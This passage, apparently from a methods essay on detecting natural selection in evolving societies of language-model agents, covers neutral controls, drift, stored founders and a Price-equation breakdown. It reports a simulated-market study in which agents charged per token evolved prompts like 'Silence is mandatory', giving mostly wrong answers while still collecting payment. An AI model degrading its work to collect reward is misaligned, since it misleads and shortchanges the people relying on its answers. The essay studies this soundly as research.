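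This control matters more for language models than for Echo, because a model's own biases can affect every text it rewrites. In *Mutation Without Variation*, Gurkan, Stonedahl and Wilensky (2026) had models make chains of 300 successive changes to small programs that steered an agent around a grid. They accepted every valid change, so there was no selection. In 87% of the chains, more than 93% of the changes led back to a program structure that had already appeared. A conventional mutation method, which replaces a random part of the program with randomly generated code, did not converge in a comparable way.

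Someone who saw separate families of instructions become alike in this way might conclude that selection had favoured the shared form. Gurkan and colleagues studied the structure of programs, not the conduct of agents, so their result does not show whether rewriting makes social instructions more selfish. However, it does mean that we cannot safely assume rewriting has no direction. They also found that the speed of convergence depended on the model and the wording of the prompt, so each society needs its own control.

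Biologists also have to distinguish selection from other causes of change. Teotónio, Estes and colleagues (2017), in *Experimental Evolution with Caenorhabditis Nematodes*, describe attempts to breed roundworms for larger and smaller bodies. A tendency of mutations to make worms smaller could explain how body size responded.

A comparison with a control can also mislead if it uses totals. In *Flow-Lenia* (2025), a study of evolving patterns in a simulated continuous medium, two versions of the world scored higher than the basic version on a standard measure of evolutionary activity. The order reversed when the researchers divided each score by the world's total mass. Similarly, a society that has doubled in size will have more attacks even if no agent has become more aggressive.

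### Drift and repeated runs

A neutral model gives every individual the same expected number of offspring, as *Stochastic Models of Evolution in Genetics, Ecology and Linguistics* explains, but the actual numbers vary, and that variation is the source of drift. Take the earlier society of 20 agents, half of them selfish, in which newborns copy their parent's strategy exactly. If the program now draws a random parent for each of 20 newborns, the selfish share in the next generation has a standard deviation of

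√(0.5 × 0.5 / 20) = 0.11

In the earlier example, selection raised the share of selfish agents by 0.10. Chance alone moves the share about as far in a typical generation. A rise of at least 0.10, from 10 selfish agents to 12 or more, occurs in about a quarter of random draws.

Repeating the experiment helps distinguish selection from luck, because chance differences tend to cancel out across runs. Ten runs of one generation produce 200 newborns. If parents are chosen at random, 120 or more of those newborns will be selfish only about three times in a thousand.

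Running one simulation for longer is no substitute for repeating it, because chance changes accumulate over generations. After ten generations of randomly chosen parents, the standard deviation of the selfish share has grown to 0.32. Drift can be even faster in some worlds. If four of the 20 agents live beside all the food and leave five offspring each, and their strategies are unrelated to where they live, the standard deviation is 0.23 after a single generation. A control that draws each parent independently would understate this drift, so both the real run and the control need repeating.

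Selection and drift leave different patterns across repeated runs. *The roles of history, chance, and natural selection*, a study of antibiotic resistance, describes populations that all start from one clone. If the populations spread apart while their average stays the same, chance is the main cause. Natural selection is the best explanation if they all move in one direction and stay close together. The evidence for selection is weaker for agents, because a biased copying model would also push every run in one direction, and only the neutral control can distinguish that bias from selection.

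### Reversed payoffs and rare newcomers

To test directly whether the outcome depends on who reproduces, researchers can make the program favour the agents with the lowest payoffs, instead of the highest, when it chooses parents. The agents still play the same game with the same prompts, so any tendency of the model to become more selfish should appear with either selection rule.

If the effects of copying bias and selection add together, comparing the normal and reversed runs can separate them. For example, if selfishness rises by 30 percentage points in the normal runs and falls by 10 in the reversed ones, the effect of selection is half the difference between the two changes, or 20 points. The effect of copying bias is their average, a rise of 10 points, so selfishness should also rise by about 10 points in the neutral control. A very different result there would mean that the effects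 do not add, perhaps because selfishness had nearly reached its maximum.

Another experiment begins with 19 restrained agents and one selfish newcomer. If agents turn selfish because food is short, the restrained families should become selfish too. If selection is the cause, the increase in selfishness should come mainly from the newcomer's descendants, whom researchers can identify from the log.

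Most selfish newcomers will disappear even if selfishness helps them get copied. In laboratory work on worms reviewed by Teotónio and colleagues, drift eliminated most beneficial mutants. In the Moran process described earlier, a newcomer in a population of 20 has a 5% chance of taking over if it has no advantage, and a 33% chance if it is one and a half times as likely as the others to be copied. We would therefore expect about one takeover in 20 runs without the advantage and about seven with it. The probability of four or more takeovers is about 1.6% without the advantage and about 94% with it.

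The best comparison is a second set of runs in which the newcomer has a restrained instruction with unusual wording. A society of selfish agents with one restrained newcomer is also worth testing, because a strategy that succeeds when rare can fail when common, as the swings in Suzuki and Arita's society suggest.

### Founders kept on file

Microbiologists freeze samples of their founding populations to compare with later generations. Researchers studying agents can keep exact copies of the founders' instructions, because they are text. They can then put founders and descendants through the same situations and see whether the descendants behave more selfishly. If they do not, the rise in selfishness during the run came from hunger, crowding or some other change in the environment. The model's weights must also stay the same, which is not guaranteed when a company serves the model over the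 internet.

Comparing later agents with stored founders can also show whether selection has done more than sort the original agents. Chong and colleagues ran a population of 12 bargaining agents for 40 generations and scored it against six founders that they kept unchanged. When the model made children by freely rewriting agents' prompts, the average score rose from 0.66 to 0.74 because weak bargainers left the population. The children scored no better than the agents whose prompts had been rewritten (the average difference was −0.001), and the final average did not beat the best founder in any of the three runs. When children received added rules from successful agents, the average rose to 0.85 and beat the best founder in all three runs.

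The same standard applies to selfishness. If the average descendant is more selfish than the most selfish founder, the removal of restrained agents cannot fully explain the increase. Copying bias could, so the neutral control is still needed.

Researchers can also easily overestimate the most extreme founder's score. Chong and colleagues at first scored each founder on six matches per run, and the highest score among the same 12 prompts ranged from 0.74 to 0.88 across nine runs. When they pooled all 54 matches per founder, the highest score was 0.77. The highest of several noisy measurements is usually too high, so founders need more testing than a single run provides.

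### The Price terms from a run's log

The usual Price equation can credit selection with a change that would have happened anyway, as in the earlier example where the model wrote selfish strategies 70% of the time. Okasha's remedy, which looks at the offspring's trait instead of the parent's, avoids this. Let o be the average selfishness of an agent's offspring on the standard task, m the average of o over all agents in the parent generation, counting each agent once, and w the number of offspring each agent leaves. Then

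Δz̄ = (m − z̄) + Cov(w, o)/w̄

The first part is the change that copying would have caused if every agent had reproduced equally. The second is the extra change caused by some agents reproducing more than others. In the 70% example, the first part is 0.2 and the second is zero, which matches what happened. For the three ways of passing on strategies in the earlier table, the second part is 0.10, 0.05 and 0.

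An agent without offspring has no value of o. In nature that would be a serious gap, but here the researcher can fill it by having the model rewrite the agent's instruction and testing the result without releasing it into the world. Making a few such test copies for every agent would also make o less noisy.

As with the usual version, chance alone can make the second part positive in a single run, so the researcher should calculate both parts for every generation of every run and check whether the second is positive on average across runs.

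### A market that rewards accuracy or silence

*LLM Evolution in a Simple Simulated Market* (Pilgrim, Krupenye and colleagues, October 2026) provides the clearest demonstration so far of selection among language-model agents, though it involved no social behaviour. The study gave populations of 20 agents the same kind of calculation in each of 25 rounds, such as (60494 × 65125) − (15306 × 43936). All the agents ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and differed only in their system prompts. The founding agents' prompts were rewritten versions of a two-sentence description of an arithmetic service.

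Each agent started with 1,000 units of currency and earned 100 for every answer, right or wrong. One market fined agents 500 units per error, while the other instead charged them one unit per token written. An agent whose balance fell below zero left the population. The program then picked a parent at random from the five survivors with the highest profit per round, and Claude rewrote the parent's prompt for a new agent, which also started with 1,000 units.

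These rules put strong pressure on the agents. In the market with fines, an agent had to answer at least 80% of the sums correctly to avoid losing money in the long run, and it went bankrupt if its first three answers were wrong. In the market that charged for tokens, an agent had to average no more than 100 tokens per answer. The founders averaged about 309, and an agent that continued at that rate would go bankrupt in the fifth round.

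In the neutral control, no agent earned or paid anything. The program removed two random agents each round and replaced them with rewritten copies of other random agents. Pilgrim and colleagues ran each condition ten times.

| Condition | Accuracy, first round | Accuracy, last round | Tokens per answer, first round | Tokens per answer, last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fines for errors | 37% | 94% | 312 | 443 |
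| Charges for tokens | 37% | 10% | 309 | 160 |
| Neutral control | 38% | 67% | 310 | 383 |

All four changes in the two markets were statistically significant. In the final round, the market with fines was more accurate than the control (p = 0.041, after correction for the number of tests), and the market with charges was less accurate (p = 0.005) and used fewer tokens (p = 0.002) than the control. Token use also rose in the market with fines, but not clearly more than in the control (p = 0.212), so Pilgrim and colleagues attribute only the other three changes to selection.

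The agents could not have planned any of this, because they had no memory, received no feedback, and had no information about payments or bankruptcy. Claude also lacked this information when it rewrote the prompts, since its instructions asked only for variation. The market was already close to a common-garden experiment, because every agent answered the same sums and no newborn inherited money. The two payment rules were also close to a reversal of payoffs, but they were not exact opposites, because one tied payment to errors and the other to length.

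Accuracy also rose in the neutral control, by 29 points, which complicates the result. This was about half the rise in the market with fines. It was not significant after correction (p = 0.117), but a real bias might easily go undetected in ten runs. Pilgrim and colleagues accept that Claude may tend to write prompts that lead to longer and more accurate answers.

The control may also overstate how much copying bias raised accuracy in the market with fines. About 19 newcomers per run worked in that market, against nearly 50 in the control, so its prompts were rewritten far fewer times. If copying bias grows in proportion to the number of rewrites, it would have added about 11 points there instead of 29. A shadow that copied the timing of births and deaths from each market, as Echo's did, would have avoided this mismatch. The evidence from the other market is stronger, because accuracy fell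 there even though any copying bias was probably raising it.

Family trees support the same conclusion. On average, 6.7 founders still had descendants in the final round of the control, compared with 5.1 in the market with fines and 1.3 in the market with charges. In eight of the ten runs with charges, every surviving agent descended from one founder, which never happened in the control even though turnover was almost the same. Family trees would not be enough by themselves, because always choosing parents from the five most profitable agents can concentrate descent even if those agents were just lucky.

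The market with charges had not settled when the runs ended. At 160 tokens per answer, the average agent was still losing 60 units a round, so a longer run might have produced even shorter answers. The published tests don't compare the last agents with the best founders in either market, so it is unclear whether selection produced new abilities or mainly spread prompts that were good from the start.

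The market with charges neither rewarded nor penalized accuracy. Accuracy collapsed there because successful agents wrote out less of their working, and Claude answers long sums better when it writes its working out. Accuracy and token use had a correlation of 0.82 across the 1,751 agents in the study and 0.78 within the neutral control, so the link came from the model rather than from either market. Successful prompts in the market with charges included "You are a silent calculator" and "Silence is mandatory", while those in the other market included "Double-check your calculations".

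Pilgrim and colleagues compare the silent agents to the selfish systems that Hendrycks expects, because the agents collect payment for useless answers without pursuing any interest of their own. A real customer would be worse off, but these agents never meet, trade or communicate, and none can take anything from another. The experiment therefore shows that selection can change what language-model agents do, including in ways that nobody rewarded, but not that it makes them selfish towards one another. Replacing the sums with a public-goods game would test whether it does.

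### How a positive result can mislead

Echo's agents passed a fixed percentage of their spare resources to their offspring, and many agent societies have a similar rule. Such a rule can make a selfish family grow without making the population more selfish. An agent that robs its neighbours may give each newborn a large store of food, so that the newborn reproduces early and has many descendants. If the newborns have no greater tendency to rob than other agents, the log will record the robber's descendants taking over while robbery stays as common as before. Inherited territory can have the same effect. Besides testing offspring in a common garden, a researcher can repeat the run with every newborn starting at a random place with the same amount of food. If selfishness still spreads, it did not need inherited wealth or territory to do so.

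If the model that does the copying is told the goal, it may make every new agent more selfish, whoever the parent was. A neutral control, which picks parents at random but gives the model the same instructions, will reveal this bias. But if the model is also given several possible parents with their scores, it can imitate the best one. Selection then happens during copying, even when those parents were picked at random, so the control should also shuffle the scores. Pilgrim and colleagues avoided this problem by giving Claude only one prompt and no scores.

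Correlated traits make it hard to tell what selection favoured. Suppose a society charges agents for tokens and becomes more selfish. Selfishness may have helped agents reproduce, or brief prompts may have spread and made agents more selfish as a side effect. Brevity could also make agents more cooperative, since one model in Liu and colleagues' games cooperated far more when it answered directly than when it reasoned first. To separate the effects of selfishness and brevity, a researcher can write four kinds of founding instruction (brief and selfish, brief and restrained, long and selfish, long and restrained) and count the copies each leaves. Lande and Arnold's method instead uses statistics to estimate each trait's effect on reproduction while holding the others constant. It works poorly if the traits nearly always occur together, and it cannot correct for a trait that nobody measured.

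With too few runs, researchers can miss selection or see it where there was none. Teotónio and colleagues simulated evolving populations and tested how well they could detect selection using 2, 5 or 15 of them. An 80% chance of detection required a moderate to high number of populations, with many individuals measured in each. A change from the ancestors was much easier to detect than a difference from a control. In agent societies, the comparison with a control is the one that reveals copying bias, so testing for that bias needs the most runs.

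A 2026 breeding experiment, *Parallel adaptive responses to postponed reproduction increase lifespan and immune defense*, illustrates both risks. Using ten replicate populations, it found small, consistent genetic responses that smaller studies may have lacked the power to detect. The researchers also saw three other apparent changes in a subset of their comparison populations, but these were no longer significant when they analysed all ten together.

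Having many agents does not make up for having few runs, because agents in the same run share ancestors. Pilgrim and colleagues had 200 agents alive at the end of each condition but used ten values in each test, one per run. If all 20 survivors in a run descend from one founder, their similar accuracy is closer to one independent observation than to 20.

### The earlier societies

Most of the societies described so far have passed only some of these tests, often because their designers were asking a different question.

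| Society | Evidence about selection so far | Most useful next test |
|---|---|---|
| Masumori and Ikegami | Births, but no known inherited differences | None until newborns inherit something that varies |
| Moroni and colleagues | An inherited marker, with shared sugar and location as rival explanations | Same situation for every agent, with only the marker changed |
| *TerraLingua* | Inherited personality traits over many generations | Neutral shadow, then offspring counted by trait |
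| Suzuki and Arita | Inherited descriptions, 15 runs and large swings | Neutral control for the rewriting |
| Willis and colleagues | Exact copying of labels, unbiased mutation and 100 runs | Conduct compared across generations, as well as labels |
| Zúñiga Bolívar | Takeover rates compared with chance over 500 runs | New sets of strategies for each attitude |

Willis and colleagues' large groups provide better evidence of selection for selfishness among interacting agents than the arithmetic market does, although the designers had supplied the label that spread.

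*TerraLingua* would be the easiest society to investigate further because its inherited traits are numbers and its mutation rule is known. A computer could generate thousands of neutral shadows from the record of births and deaths without calling a language model. If average honesty-humility fell further in the real runs than in nearly all of their shadows, selection would be a plausible cause.

In Vallinder and Hughes's best run with each model, the average share of resources that agents gave away rose by 4.35% per generation with Claude and fell by 1.65% with GPT-4o. Selection could have caused either trend, but so could the copying bias that they suspect, and they had no neutral control to distinguish the two.

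A control for that experiment would keep every prompt the same, choose the six survivors at random and shuffle the scores shown to newcomers. If Claude's societies became more generous at the same rate, the rewriting would be responsible. If they did so only when the richest half survived and the scores were real, selection would be the better explanation. Further runs that kept the poorest half could confirm it.
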